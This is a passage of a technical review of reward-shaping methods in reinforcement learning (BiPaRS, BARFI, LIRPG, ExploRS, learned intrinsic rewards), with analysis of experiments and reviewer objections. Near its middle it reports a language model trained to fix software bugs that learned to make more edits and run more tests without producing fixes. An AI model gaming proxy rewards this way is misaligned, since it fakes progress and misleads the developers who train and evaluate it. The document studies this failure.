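In cartpole, a standard control task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. In Hu and colleagues' version, an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart leaves its track, or after 200 steps. The true reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise. The helpful proxy gives 0.1 whenever the agent pushes the cart in the direction the pole is leaning, which tends to straighten the pole.

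Hu and colleagues trained all the agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. They compared the three versions of BiPaRS with PPO on the true reward alone, plain addition of the proxy, and dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), a method meant to turn any reward into a potential. All BiPaRS weights started at 1, so BiPaRS began as plain addition. They trained each method for 1.2 million steps on each of 20 random seeds.

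When the agent could choose only between two pushes, PPO alone levelled off at about 170 steps per episode, and all the shaping methods came close to 200. When it could also choose the size of the force, the gap between PPO and the shaping methods was small. The BiPaRS weights stayed positive throughout. With continuous forces, the average weight rose from 1 to about 1.5 in the one-step version and to about 1.8 in the incremental version.

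The harmful proxy does the opposite, subtracting 0.1 from the reward whenever the pole's tilt shrinks. By a rough calculation, if the agent keeps the pole up for 200 steps and the tilt shrinks on half of them, the discounted proxy penalty at a weight of 1 is about 9, while the penalty for dropping the pole is only 1. The agent is therefore penalized less for dropping the pole at any weight above about 0.11.

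When the proxy penalized straightening the pole, plain addition and DPBA did badly throughout. With continuous forces, the explicit-mapping version of BiPaRS reached about 130 steps, and the other two versions reached about 180, close to PPO alone. With a choice of two pushes, these two versions finished above PPO alone. The average weights became negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus.

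Hu and colleagues then trained new policies with the weight functions from these runs held fixed. The new agents learned much faster than before and ended up outperforming PPO trained on the true reward alone. This suggests that the learned weights were good, and that much of the lost performance in the original runs came from the time it took to learn them, which a designer who trains only once can't avoid.

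The outer-level step size is a more serious concern. Hu and colleagues set the weight function's learning rate to 0.00001 for the helpful proxy and to 0.0005, 50 times higher, for the harmful and random ones. They explain that this was to move the weights away from 1 quickly. At the lower rate, the average weight moved by only 0.5 to 0.8 over all of training with the helpful proxy. A fall of that size would leave the weight on the harmful proxy between 0.2 and 0.5, still above the break-even value of 0.11. They could choose the higher rate because they knew the proxy was bad. The higher rate might have worked just as well with the helpful proxy, but they report no such test.

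It is also unclear how consistent the runs were. A NeurIPS reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper complained that the cartpole plots had no error bars, so the average of 130 steps may include some runs that failed completely.

Another reviewer noticed a plotted weight of about −100 and asked whether the scale was logarithmic. At that weight, the agent would gain 10 each time the pole straightened and lose only 1 for dropping it, so the proxy would far outweigh the true reward. This is harmless in cartpole because the agent can collect the bonus only while the pole stays up. But in the corridor, if the proxy subtracted 1 for each step towards the goal, a weight of −0.03 would recreate the reward for progress that makes pacing more rewarding than finishing.

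In another test, the proxy consisted of random values between −1 and 1. With continuous forces, explicit mapping did best, at about 170 steps. With two pushes, all three versions reached about 150, which beat plain addition and DPBA but fell short of the 170 PPO reached alone. Hu and colleagues consider this test no easier than the inverted one, since similar states can have opposite proxy rewards. Changing the sign of the weight everywhere doesn't help, and a sensible outer level would push the weights towards zero. But the paper discusses only the step counts for this test, so it is unclear whether the weights fell or the agents learned in spite of them.

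### One weight or many

The helpful and harmful proxies are each as good or bad in one state as in any other, so a single weight should be enough to correct either. A reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper suspected that a single weight might do better than a weight function, and asked for a comparison. In cartpole with continuous forces, agents with a single learned weight learned faster and better than all the others with either proxy. The weight functions had learned nearly the same value in every state anyway.

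A single weight pools the evidence from every state, which should matter even more if true returns are rare.

At the same reviewer's suggestion, Hu and colleagues also built a mixed proxy. It gave the agent 0.1 for reducing the pole's tilt when the pole leaned right and subtracted 0.1 for doing so when it leaned left. A single weight of either sign is therefore misleading on one side, the left if it is positive and the right if it is negative. The versions with state-dependent weights did best on this proxy, and the single-weight version did worse than it had with the uniform proxies.

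To show that the weights varied, Hu and colleagues plotted the explicit-mapping version's weights for 100 states, with different cart positions and pole angles but fixed speeds. The weights change considerably across the plot, but the marks on its colour scale run only from 0.5 to 1.5, which suggests that the weight stayed positive even in the states where the proxy was misleading. The agent may have done well because the proxy was weaker in those states, without the outer level having found the right sign for the weight.

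They also repeated the mixed test with every weight starting at zero instead of 1. All three versions then learned less well, probably because the agent at first got no benefit from the good half of the proxy. Starting at zero protects against a bad proxy, but it gives up some of the early help a proxy is meant to provide.

### Robots with a penalty on effort

Hu and colleagues' larger tests used five simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: a swimmer, a hopper, a humanoid, a two-legged walker and the running HalfCheetah. The true reward was the standard one for each robot. The proxy was

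$$f(s,a)=w\Big(0.25-\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}|a_i|\Big),$$

where $L$ is the number of joints, $a_i$ is the torque on joint $i$, and $w$ is a constant between 10 and 100 that puts the proxy on the same scale as the true reward. It rewards a robot for using little force, and a robot that uses too little force cannot move well. The weights again started at 1, but this time Hu and colleagues restricted them to the range from −1 to 1. Each method had ten seeds.

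The result was clearest for the hopper, where the one-step and incremental versions of BiPaRS earned far more true reward than the other methods. With these versions, the hopper's average torque fell at first and then rose again, as one would expect if the agent first followed the proxy and the outer level then reduced the proxy's weight. The walker's torque also rose. In the swimmer and HalfCheetah, BiPaRS only slowed the decline in torque.

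Torque is indirect evidence about the weight, because PPO can also learn to use more force when the true reward favours it. The true reward arrives at almost every step in these tasks, so the outer level received far more information than it would in a sparse task.

A reviewer objected that the torque limit came from work on safety, where it was meant to keep forces low even if that lowered the reward, so an outer level that learns to ignore it gets "back to square one". Hu and colleagues replied that they were interested only in whether their methods could raise the true reward when a proxy conflicted with it. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but the objection applies to the whole approach. The outer level sets a proxy's weight only by its effect on the stated true reward. If the designer added the proxy because the true reward left something out, the outer level will remove that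 correction.

### BARFI with good, bad and partly good proxies

Gupta and colleagues built their CartPole proxies from a hand-tuned controller that solves the task. The helpful proxy gives 5 when the agent's action matches the controller's and −1 when it doesn't. The misaligned proxy is the negative of the helpful one. The true reward in the usual version of CartPole is 1 for every step the pole stays up, and the highest score here is 500. If the misaligned proxy is simply added to the true reward, copying the controller earns −4 per step, while doing the opposite earns 2 per step until the pole falls.

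The other task with two proxies was MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The car receives a reward of 1 at the top of the hill and 0 otherwise. One proxy rewards the car for accelerating in the direction it is already moving, a strategy that works. The other rewards speed in either direction, which helps the car climb but also rewards it for speeding around in the valley.

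| Method | CartPole, helpful | CartPole, misaligned | MountainCar, helpful | MountainCar, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 ± 9.4 | 475.5 ± 15.5 | 0.99 ± 0.0 | 0.90 ± 0.1 |
| Plain addition | 498.9 ± 1.0 | 9.04 ± 0.2 | 0.99 ± 0.0 | 0.63 ± 0.1 |
| Potential-based shaping | 8.98 ± 0.2 | 500 ± 0.0 | 0.00 ± 0.0 | 0.00 ± 0.0 |

BARFI is the only method that does well in all four columns. It scored slightly below plain addition with the helpful CartPole proxy, but this loss is small compared with the collapse it avoided with the misaligned one. Gupta and colleagues list one set of BARFI settings per task, apparently for both proxies. This makes their CartPole comparison more convincing than the one for BiPaRS, where the experimenters changed the outer step size to suit the proxy.

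They tuned those settings separately for each task, usually with about ten seeds per setting, then ran the best ones on more seeds. The experiments took 15 to 16 years of processor time in total. A designer who could train only once would have to borrow settings from a different task.

A high score in CartPole doesn't show that BARFI lowered the proxy's weight, because BARFI's free reward term can offset the proxy's effect. If that term adds 5 at every step and the misaligned proxy keeps its full weight of 1, copying the controller earns 1 per step, or about 99 in total over 500 steps with a discount factor of 0.99. Doing the opposite earns 7 per step but ends the episode after nine steps, for a total of about 61, so the agent does better by balancing the pole. The paper reports no CartPole weights that would show whether BARFI lowered the proxy's weight or offset its effect in this way.

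The MountainCar result with the speed proxy is closer to the case of rare true returns, because an episode that ends in the valley earns nothing. The improvement from 0.63 to 0.90 is substantial. But plain addition already succeeded fairly often, so the proxy had not trapped the agent, and the outer level had successes to learn from. It is also unclear from the average of 0.90 whether a few runs failed completely.

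### Weight maps and an amplified penalty

The grid that gives 100 at the goal and 50 for every entry into the central cell is a harder test in this respect. When the proxy was simply added to the true reward, the agent looped around the centre, collecting a great deal of proxy reward without reaching the goal. BARFI solved the task, and Gupta and colleagues' map of the learned weights shows that it penalised the agent for entering the central cell. This penalty is desirable because the true reward comes only at the goal, and the proxy can keep an agent away from it indefinitely.

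Timing probably made the correction easier. BARFI collected 150 episodes with the untrained policy, then made 165 policy updates before changing the reward. An untrained policy can reach the goal of a small grid by wandering, so the stored episodes probably included some successes, and the policy had little time to learn to loop. Correcting a policy that already looped would have been much harder.

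In another grid test, the proxy misled only near the start, where it gave the agent more reward for being further from the goal. Near the goal, it correctly gave more reward for being closer. BARFI learned weights that cancelled the proxy's positive reward near the start, and it outperformed plain addition. This is better evidence for state-dependent correction than the BiPaRS heat map, because the weights turned negative where the proxy was misleading. The researchers used 40 seeds. Their plot of the resulting reward adds only the true reward and the weighted proxy, leaving out the free term, so it doesn't show the complete reward the policy trained on.

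For HalfCheetah, Gupta and colleagues used forward movement as the true reward and the standard penalty on joint torque as the proxy. All the methods learned with the usual penalty, but when it was four times as large, only BARFI and its unrolled version made progress, on average over 15 trials. A learned weight of 0.25 on the larger penalty would restore the standard balance.

The learned reward was simpler here than in the other tasks, with only a constant and a weight on the penalty. Every HalfCheetah episode has the same length, so the constant can't change which policy is best. BARFI therefore probably succeeded by lowering the weight, although reusing stored episodes may also have helped. As in the BiPaRS robot tests, the true reward was available at every step.

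### Why potential-based shaping scored 500

Potential-based shaping scored perfectly with the misaligned CartPole proxy but failed completely with the helpful one. Both results have the same cause, so the perfect score doesn't show that the method is better than BARFI. Gupta and colleagues used the action-dependent proxy itself as the potential, which voids the usual guarantee. They attribute both scores to the small penalty that such a potential gives for two good actions in a row, which becomes a small bonus when the proxy is reversed.

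With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty or bonus is only 0.05 per step, which is too small to outweigh the true reward of 1 for keeping the pole up. The policy update magnifies the effect. When the agent updates the probability of an action, it adds up the rewards from that step onwards. The shaping rewards in this sum telescope to

$$-\Phi(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\Phi$ is the potential, if it is zero at the end of the episode. The matching positive term $\gamma\Phi(s_t,a_t)$ belongs to the step before, so the update leaves it out. With the helpful proxy as the potential, every good action loses 5 and every bad action gains 1. The agent in effect trains on the misaligned proxy, which explains why its score of 8.98 is so close to the 9.04 from simply adding that proxy.

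With the misaligned proxy, the sign reverses again and every good action gains 5. Potential-based shaping reverses the designer's advice whether it is good or bad, so the score of 500 is not evidence that the method can detect a bad proxy.

The speed proxy in MountainCar depends only on the state, so it is a valid potential and leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. This is consistent with the score of 0.00, since an untrained agent rarely succeeds at the task.

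### The reviewers' objections

A NeurIPS reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper considered it slightly misleading to call the inverted cartpole proxy harmful, since it contains all the information of the helpful one and needs only a change of sign. The same is true of the misaligned CartPole proxy that Gupta and colleagues used with BARFI. These proxies produced the most dramatic results in the two papers, but they are particularly easy to correct, because a learned weight that moves in the right direction for long enough passes zero and turns the bad proxy into a good one. A change of sign would not fix the random proxy, the central bonus in the grid or the speed reward in MountainCar.

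The same reviewer saw little value in learning to ignore obviously bad proxies ("just turn them off!") and thought it would be more useful to improve a proxy that is roughly right. Hu and colleagues responded with the mixed proxy, and the reviewer raised the paper's score from 6 to 7. The objection is sound when the designer knows that the proxy is bad. When the designer doesn't know, switching the proxy off means giving up any help it might provide. The 50-fold difference in learning rates is important because a method then has to keep good proxies and correct bad ones with the same settings.

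Another reviewer rejected DPBA as a baseline, citing a 2020 workshop paper by Behboudian and others that proved its theory wrong. The reviewer suggested ordinary potential-based shaping instead, and noted that the authors' reply had not addressed the problem. The comparison with DPBA therefore shows little about potential-based methods. The comparisons with plain addition and with PPO on the true reward are unaffected, and they matter more for deciding whether a learned weight helps.

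This reviewer's main concern was that BiPaRS doesn't guarantee policy invariance, so the best policy under the shaped reward may differ from the best policy under the true one. Hu and colleagues replied that an exact solution of their two-level problem is an optimal policy for the original task, and that with neural networks, making good use of the proxy seems more important than invariance. The first claim is true, but neither the theory nor the experiments can guarantee an exact solution. The convergence theorems for related algorithms guarantee only stationary points, some of which have bad weights. The second claim did not persuade the reviewer, who kept a negative score. Another reviewer also called the lack of invariance problematic but still thought the paper very good.

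One reviewer wrote that the results did not distinguish the three versions of BiPaRS well, and that the paper offered little theory on when to prefer each. Explicit mapping did worse than the other two with the inverted proxy but was the best of the three with the random one, so these results don't suggest a general rule for choosing between them.

The meta-reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper nevertheless concluded that the experiments clearly show the method "working as intended", and asked for the additional tests to be included in the final version. That version includes the single-weight and mixed-proxy tests.

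### How demanding the tests were

| Test | When true reward arrives | Random true reward? | How the proxy misleads | Weight reported? | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, cartpole, inverted | At every fall | No | Penalises straightening the pole | Yes, average | 20 |
| Same, random proxy | At every fall | No | Has no relation to the task | No | 20 |
| Same, mixed proxy | At every fall | No | Wrong when the pole leans left | For 100 states | Not stated |
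| Same, five robots | Almost every step | No | Favours too little force | No, only torque | 10 |
| Gupta and colleagues, CartPole | Every step | No | Penalises a good controller's actions | No | Not stated; 20 in related plots |
| Same, MountainCar | On success only | No | Rewards speed in any direction | No | Not stated; 20 in related plots |
| Same, grid with central bonus | On success only | No | Pays for repeated visits | Yes, map | 40 |
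| Same, partly misleading grid | On success only | No | Holds the agent near the start | Yes, map | 40 |
| Same, HalfCheetah | Every step | No | Penalises effort too heavily | No | 15 |

Hu and colleagues describe their cartpole task as sparse, and the agent may go 199 steps without any true reward. But the reward is not sparse over episodes, because every fall brings a penalty. The agent updates every 20,000 steps, so if the pole falls after 20 steps on average, each batch contains 1,000 falls. Their discount factor of 0.999 also makes an early fall slightly worse than a late one. A fall after 20 steps has a discounted return of about −0.98 and a fall after 100 steps about −0.90, so even an agent that always fails can learn that later falls are better.

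In cartpole, a misleading proxy gives the outer level more evidence. As the policy gets worse, the pole falls sooner, so each batch contains more episodes and more penalties. In a task that rewards only success, the evidence disappears as the policy gets worse, because the policy stops succeeding.

Only the MountainCar and grid tests have this structure, and in both the agents could still find the goal often enough for the outer level to work. Neither paper measures how performance changes as successes become rarer. This could be tested simply by lengthening the grid step by step and recording how many runs correct the weight before the successes stop.

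None of the tests made the true reward random. Returns still varied between episodes because start positions differed and the policies sampled their actions, but the same sequence of events always earned the same reward, so the outer level never had to distinguish a better action from a lucky one. It would be easy to add chance to cartpole, but if only one fall in ten brought the penalty, an agent that fell after 20 steps would still see about 100 penalties per batch. A demanding test would need a reward that is both rare and random.

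### Tests that are still missing

Searches of the research literature in late 2026 found no replication of either paper's tests with bad proxies, and no similar test with random true rewards. The closest thing to independent evidence is *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021), which used the incremental version of BiPaRS as a baseline only in cartpole, because the other tasks had no hand-made proxy for BiPaRS to weight. The paper's own method, ROSA, learned markedly better in that task than its best competitor. The experiment compared learning performance with sparse rewards, but did not test whether BiPaRS can correct a bad proxy.

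The searches also found no test of a proxy that agrees with the task early in training and diverges later, though such tests may exist under other names. The corridor's reward for progress is such a proxy, since it helps the agent until the agent discovers pacing. As in the three-action task, a one-step meta-gradient would raise the weight while the proxy is useful, and might make the proxy too strong by the time it begins to mislead. The inverted cartpole proxy, by contrast, is wrong from the beginning, so the outer level can start lowering the weight at once.

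A corridor with a starting weight of 0.03 and a goal that gives a reward on only one visit in ten would combine all these difficulties. Running it on hundreds of seeds would take little compute. The most informative measurement would be how often the weight falls below the break-even value before the agent stops entering the goal.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a practical case of misleading proxies, without a learned weight, in training a 14-billion-parameter language model to fix software bugs. The true reward required a working fix, which the model never produced. All its attempts at a problem therefore scored the same, and the policy gradient, which depends on differences between attempts, was zero. The developers added points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a set of changes. These proxies made the scores differ, which gave the model something to learn from,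 but it learned to make more edits and run more tests without fixing the bugs.

Each of these activities is a normal part of repairing software, so the proxy would have looked reasonable at the start. An outer level that adjusted the proxy's weight from true returns could not have corrected it, because there were no successful repairs to learn from.

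## Experiments that learn an intrinsic reward from delayed or rare returns

A hand-made proxy gives the policy a signal to follow even while every true return is zero. An intrinsic reward learned from scratch can't usefully guide the policy at that stage, because all its information about the task comes from true rewards the agent has already received. Experiments with learned rewards therefore mostly test how much true return the outer level needs before its reward becomes useful, and only incidentally whether it can reject a misleading signal.

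### Atari scores and delayed robot rewards

In 2018 Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG, their one-step meta-gradient method, on 15 Atari games. Earlier work had learned intrinsic rewards for Atari agents that planned with the game's emulator, but LIRPG's agents had to learn their policies as well as the reward. The base learner was A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm that trains a critic alongside the policy. Each agent had five runs of 50 million steps per game. Agents with the learned reward outperformed plain A2C in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine of them. In 13 games, LIRPG also beat A2C with a small constant bonus for every step the agent stayed alive.

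Winning all 15 games is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tuned their method for each game but ran plain A2C only with its default settings. For each game, they searched over six mixing coefficients and four values of another setting, and plotted the best result. If all 24 combinations differed from A2C only by chance, the best of them would still beat A2C in a given game with probability 24/25, and in all 15 games with probability 54%. The researchers had also picked games in which A2C already scored well, so true reward was not scarce for these agents.

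The robot experiments are more convincing, because LIRPG used the same settings for every robot. They covered five simulated robots (a hopper, a two-legged walker, HalfCheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid), with PPO as the base learner. Zheng and colleagues delayed the true reward, giving the agent the accumulated sum every 10, 20 or 40 steps. Each agent trained for a million steps on each of ten seeds. At a delay of 20 steps, LIRPG clearly improved on PPO for four robots but did worse on the ant. The researchers suggest that tuning for each robot might improve the results.

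They also tried training the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, while the outer level still used the true reward. This worked about as well as the mixture on three robots, worse on the hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The learned reward must therefore have contained most of the task information these policies needed. A constant bonus for staying alive could not have provided it, since such a bonus does not reward moving forward.

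### Why a delay is easier than a rare success

The agent still receives a delayed reward, only later. PPO collected 2,048 steps before each update, so with a delay of 20 steps, every batch contained about 100 rewards, however bad the policy was. A robot that moved slightly further forward received slightly more reward. The outer level therefore always had differences in true return to learn from.

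The delay makes it hard to assign credit, because each reward covers up to 20 actions without indicating which of them produced it. An intrinsic reward is well suited to this problem because it can be given at every step. Using the robot's original, undelayed reward as the intrinsic reward would remove the delay completely, so the outer level only has to recover something similar.

When success is rare, most batches contain no true reward, so there is usually nothing to redistribute. The robot results support using learned rewards when feedback is delayed, but they are poor evidence about tasks where feedback is rare.

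### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng and colleagues use one intrinsic reward function to train many agents in turn. Each agent starts from a random policy and learns only from the intrinsic reward. The outer level scores the reward function by the agent's return over its lifetime rather than over single episodes.

The reward function is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of what it has processed. Its input is the agent's history so far, including true rewards and the ends of episodes, so its reward for entering a cell can change after the agent has found the goal elsewhere. The outer level differentiates through five policy updates at a time and estimates the rest of the lifetime return with a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function $V$:

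$$G_t^{\text{life}}\approx\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\gamma^n V(\tau_{t+n}),$$

where $\tau_{t+n}$ is the agent's history $n$ steps later. $V$ takes the same history as input, so it can rise as soon as the agent has explored a new room, before the goal pays.

The researchers designed four small grid tasks to find out what such a reward would encode.

| Task | What the agents faced | What the learned reward encouraged |
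|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | A hidden goal, in a new place each lifetime | Visiting new cells until the agent found the goal, then returning to it |
| Random ABC | Object A worth −1 to 1, B worth −0.5 to 0, C worth 0 to 0.5 | Trying A and C, then repeating the better one; avoiding B |
| Key-Box | Similar objects in boxes that need a key | Collecting the key first |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Committing less to the best object shortly before a swap |

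New agents learned faster with these rewards than with the true reward, with or without a bonus for rarely visited states. In Key-Box, agents trained on the true reward never learned to open a box. In Empty Rooms, the learned reward stopped encouraging exploration once agents had found the goal, whereas the bonus kept them exploring.

Removing the history from the network's input made the rewards much worse. Scoring them by episode return instead of lifetime return also made them worse in the three tasks with objects. An agent has to try object A to learn its value, but if A is bad, the episode ends with a loss. An episode-based score penalises the reward function for encouraging that trial, even though the information helps in every later episode.

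The learned rewards also worked for agents unlike those used to train them. New agents still learned from the same reward function when left was swapped with right and up with down, or when four diagonal moves were added. The reward function also worked for Q-learning agents, although it had been trained with only actor-critic agents. RL², which transfers a recurrent policy instead of a reward, did better than the learned reward when the actions stayed the same, but it failed to adapt when they were swapped. A policy encodes which action to take, while the learned rewards depended on what the action achieved.

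Learning the reward function took a lot of experience. The researchers ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward function 200,000 times. In Empty Rooms, each update used five stretches of eight steps from every lifetime, for a total of about 512 million steps. Each lifetime was at most 20,000 steps, so this was equivalent to at least 25,000 lifetimes.

The tasks were also easier to learn from than a single hard problem would be. In Empty Rooms, the goal could be in any cell, including cells near the start, where even a random policy would soon find it. The outer level could learn from those easy lifetimes and apply the result to harder ones. An object's value changed within a lifetime only at the scheduled swaps, so one visit to A was enough to learn its value. If A's reward had been random, trying each object once would often have led the agent to settle on the wrong one.

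### Learning the reward without a meta-gradient

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, also train over many lifetimes but don't differentiate through the policy update. They treat the reward function as a second agent whose actions are the rewards it gives the first agent. PPO trains this second agent to maximise the first agent's lifetime return, and the effect of each reward on the first agent's policy is part of the second agent's environment.

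This avoids second derivatives, and the first agent can use any learning algorithm, including one that isn't differentiable. The black-box method is probably noisier than a meta-gradient, because it estimates how a reward changes the policy by trial and error instead of using the known formula. Pappalardo and colleagues name this noise as the main potential drawback, but they leave a quantitative comparison with meta-gradients to future work.

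They tested the method on MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In three of the tests, the arm had to reach a point, close a door or press a button without being told where the target was. Each test had 50 target positions for learning the reward and 50 new ones for evaluation. A new policy then had only 4,000 steps to learn, collected as two batches of four episodes. Policies succeeded more often with the learned reward than with MetaWorld's hand-designed dense reward. Policies trained only on a sparse reward for success made little or no progress.

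Comparing the rewards after two batches shows which one gets a policy started fastest. A policy trained on the dense reward might catch up in a longer run. The learned reward also had the advantage of extensive earlier training on similar tasks, and its results come from only three seeds.

A more important limitation is that the outer level trained the reward network to maximise the dense reward, although the network received only the sparse signal as input. So the experiment shows that an outer level with plenty of feedback can produce a reward that helps later agents that get little. It doesn't show that the outer level can learn from rare successes, which Pappalardo and colleagues also leave to future work. If the hand-designed dense reward were misleading, training would not push the outer level to correct it, because that reward would be its objective.

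The reward functions worked as well on new target positions as on the old ones, but much less well on new kinds of task. After training on ten kinds of task, including opening a door and pushing a puck, a reward function still improved random policies on five others, but success rates were considerably lower. The researchers also tried learning an advantage for each step instead of a reward, so that each step's score affected only that step's action. This did slightly better, although the difference was statistically significant only for pressing a button and for the ten training tasks.

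### Adding an exploration bonus: ExploRS

A designer with one task and one training run can't draw on thousands of earlier lifetimes. For that case, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (2022), proposed ExploRS, which Devidze also sets out in the thesis. The agent trains on the sum of three rewards,

$$r(s,a)+r_\phi(s,a)+B(s),$$

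where $r_\phi$ is a learned intrinsic reward and $B$ is a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

The update for $r_\phi$ explains why the bonus is necessary. For each step in the stored episodes, ExploRS moves $\phi$ in proportion to

$$\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(G_t-V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\Big[r_\phi(s_t,a_t)-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s_t)\,r_\phi(s_t,b)\Big].$$

Here $G_t$ is the true return from that step onwards and $V(s_t)$ is a critic's prediction of it. The intrinsic reward for the action taken rises relative to the other actions in that state if the episode went better than predicted, and falls if it went worse. But if the agent has never received a true reward, $G_t$ is always zero and the critic soon predicts zero, so the product becomes zero and the learned reward stays at its arbitrary starting values. LIRPG also makes no progress in this case, for the same reason.

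The update is a simplified form of Devidze's formula for a one-step meta-gradient, and it counts only the immediate intrinsic reward. It doesn't involve the derivative of the real agent's policy, so it also works for Q-learning agents, which LIRPG can't train.

The bonus depends only on $n(s)$, the number of earlier visits to a state or a group of similar states:

$$B(s)=\frac{k}{\sqrt{(k/b_0)^2+n(s)}}.$$

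The bonus starts at $b_0$ and shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. It can drive the agent towards a first success because it doesn't depend on the true reward. It should also distort the final policy less than a permanent bonus would, since it fades.

Devidze and colleagues prove that the two parts complement each other in a chain of cells. The chain has $n_1$ cells between the start and a goal on the right, and $n_2$ cells leading to a dead end on the left. The last column gives the number of steps needed to learn the optimal policy when $n_1=20$ and $n_2=40$.

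| Added reward | Steps needed | With 20 and 40 cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least $2^{n_1-1}$ on average | At least 524,288 |
| Learned reward only | At least $2^{n_1-1}$ on average | At least 524,288 |
| Bonus only | $n_1(n_1+n_2+2)$ | 1,240 |
| Both | At most $n_1+n_2+2$ | At most 62 |

A learned reward alone does not help by this measure, because the agent must first find the goal by chance. With the bonus alone, the agent finds the goal quickly but learns the value of only one more cell from each success, so it needs 20 successes. With both the learned reward and the bonus, it needs only one.

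The proof uses a much simpler algorithm than the experiments do. After the first success, the algorithm gives each state on the successful path a value based on its discounted return and uses these values as a potential. It uses no gradient, and movement is deterministic. The theorem therefore supports combining exploration with some way of passing information about a success back to the states that led to it, but it doesn't establish that a sampled meta-gradient would do this equally well.

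### A small true reward in the wrong place

The experiments included the same chain, with 20 cells to the right and 40 to the left, and episodes of 40 steps. On reaching the goal, the agent could stay there and collect a reward of 1 at every remaining step. In a second version, the agent also received a reward of 0.01 each time it stepped left from a "distractor" 15 cells to the left of the start. The distractor is part of the true reward, so the best policy ignores it only because the goal gives more reward. Going straight to the goal earns a discounted return of about 14.9 if every move succeeds, compared with about 0.10 for going to the distractor and stepping back and forth.

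The distractor, however, is much easier to find. By direct calculation, a random policy collects a reward at the goal in about one episode in 1,470, and at the distractor in about one in 87. So in most runs the first true reward comes from the distractor. Averaged over enough episodes, the goal still contributes several times as much return, so an exact gradient would favour going right. But if the outer level works from ten stored episodes, any true reward in them will usually come from the distractor, and the update will raise the intrinsic reward for going left. The policy then goes left more often and becomes even less likely to find the goal.

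Devidze and colleagues compared ExploRS with five alternatives: the true reward alone, the bonus alone, the learned reward alone, and adapted versions of LIRPG and SORS. SORS ranks episodes by true return and fits a reward that reproduces the ranking. The ranking ignores the size of the differences, so a return of 0.01 counts as better than 0 to the same degree as a return of 15 does.

Averaged over 20 runs, ExploRS performed best on the chain, with and without the distractor, for both policy-gradient and Q-learning agents. With the distractor, the learned reward alone and the two adapted methods could fail or settle on poor policies. ExploRS also performed best in a grid of four rooms with a similar distractor, using the same settings as on the chain.

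The third task, LineK, used a neural network policy and 30 runs. The agent had to pick up the one correct key out of ten at one end of a line and carry it to the goal at the other. In the version with distractors, reaching the goal without the correct key still earned 0.01. In that version, the adapted LIRPG, the adapted SORS and the learned reward alone all did worse than training on only the true reward. The learned rewards had made this small, distracting part of the true reward more attractive.

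This is some of the most direct evidence that an outer level can mislead an agent when the important true rewards are rare. However, Devidze and colleagues modified the LIRPG baseline, replacing its meta-gradient with a version of the ExploRS update that counts all future intrinsic rewards instead of only the next one. The original LIRPG also stalls when every return is zero, but it is less certain how it would respond to the distractor.

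### What was noisy

The rewards in ExploRS's experiments were "noisy" only in that random action outcomes could change the true reward for a given state and action. In the chain and the four rooms, 5% of moves did not go as the agent chose. In LineK, the action for picking up a wrong key gave the agent one of the nine wrong keys at random. The distractor's reward was always exactly 0.01.

The random keys imitate the "noisy TV" problem, in which unpredictable but worthless events keep attracting an agent that seeks novelty. Nine wrong keys create many more unfamiliar states than one correct key, so an agent guided only by the bonus can waste time on the wrong ones. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether true reward can steer the agent away from irrelevant novelty.

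A distractor that gave a reward of 1 on one visit in a hundred would have the same average reward as the one in the chain, but each reward would look as good as one at the goal, so the agent would need many visits to tell the distractor from the goal. Testing ExploRS this way would require only a small change to the chain and would show whether the outer level can handle true returns that are both rare and random.

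### Which of the older findings still hold

Zheng and colleagues' 2018 result for delayed rewards still holds for delays of the length they tested. They expected learned rewards to help offset the added difficulty of sparser true rewards, but the ExploRS experiments limit that expectation to tasks in which the agent reliably receives some useful true reward. The Atari gains are now mainly of historical interest because they depended on per-game tuning and a base learner from the 2010s.

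The 2020 finding that a learned reward can train new agents from scratch has held up better. Pappalardo and colleagues' robot results extend it from grids to continuous control, at least for variations on a familiar task. But they used the same learning algorithm and set of actions throughout, so they did not test whether a learned reward works for different kinds of agent. Their weaker results on unfamiliar tasks also suggest that the rewards learned in the 2020 grids depended on the regularities of those grids and would not work as a general method for exploring.

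Two methods from 2026 again use intrinsic rewards that a designer supplies. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) trains a separate exploratory policy on each supplied reward. It then computes the gradient of the true return at each exploratory policy and passes it back to update a base policy. The supplied rewards guide exploration without becoming part of the base policy's objective. If a supplied reward is misleading, its exploratory policy may find no true reward and contribute nothing to the update. This wastes experience but should do less harm than adding the misleading reward to the objective. The method still needs at least one exploratory policy to find true reward.

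*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a state-dependent scale for an exploration bonus. A small network sets the scale so that the scaled bonus correlates with the discounted true return that follows, which avoids differentiating through policy updates. This is close to learning the weight on a proxy reward and has a similar weakness. If every return is zero, no scale can make the bonus correlate with the return. When the agent does succeed, the two may correlate because the bonus and the true reward are common in the same part of the environment, even if following the bonus doesn't lead the agent to the reward.

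## Choosing weights by comparing whole training runs

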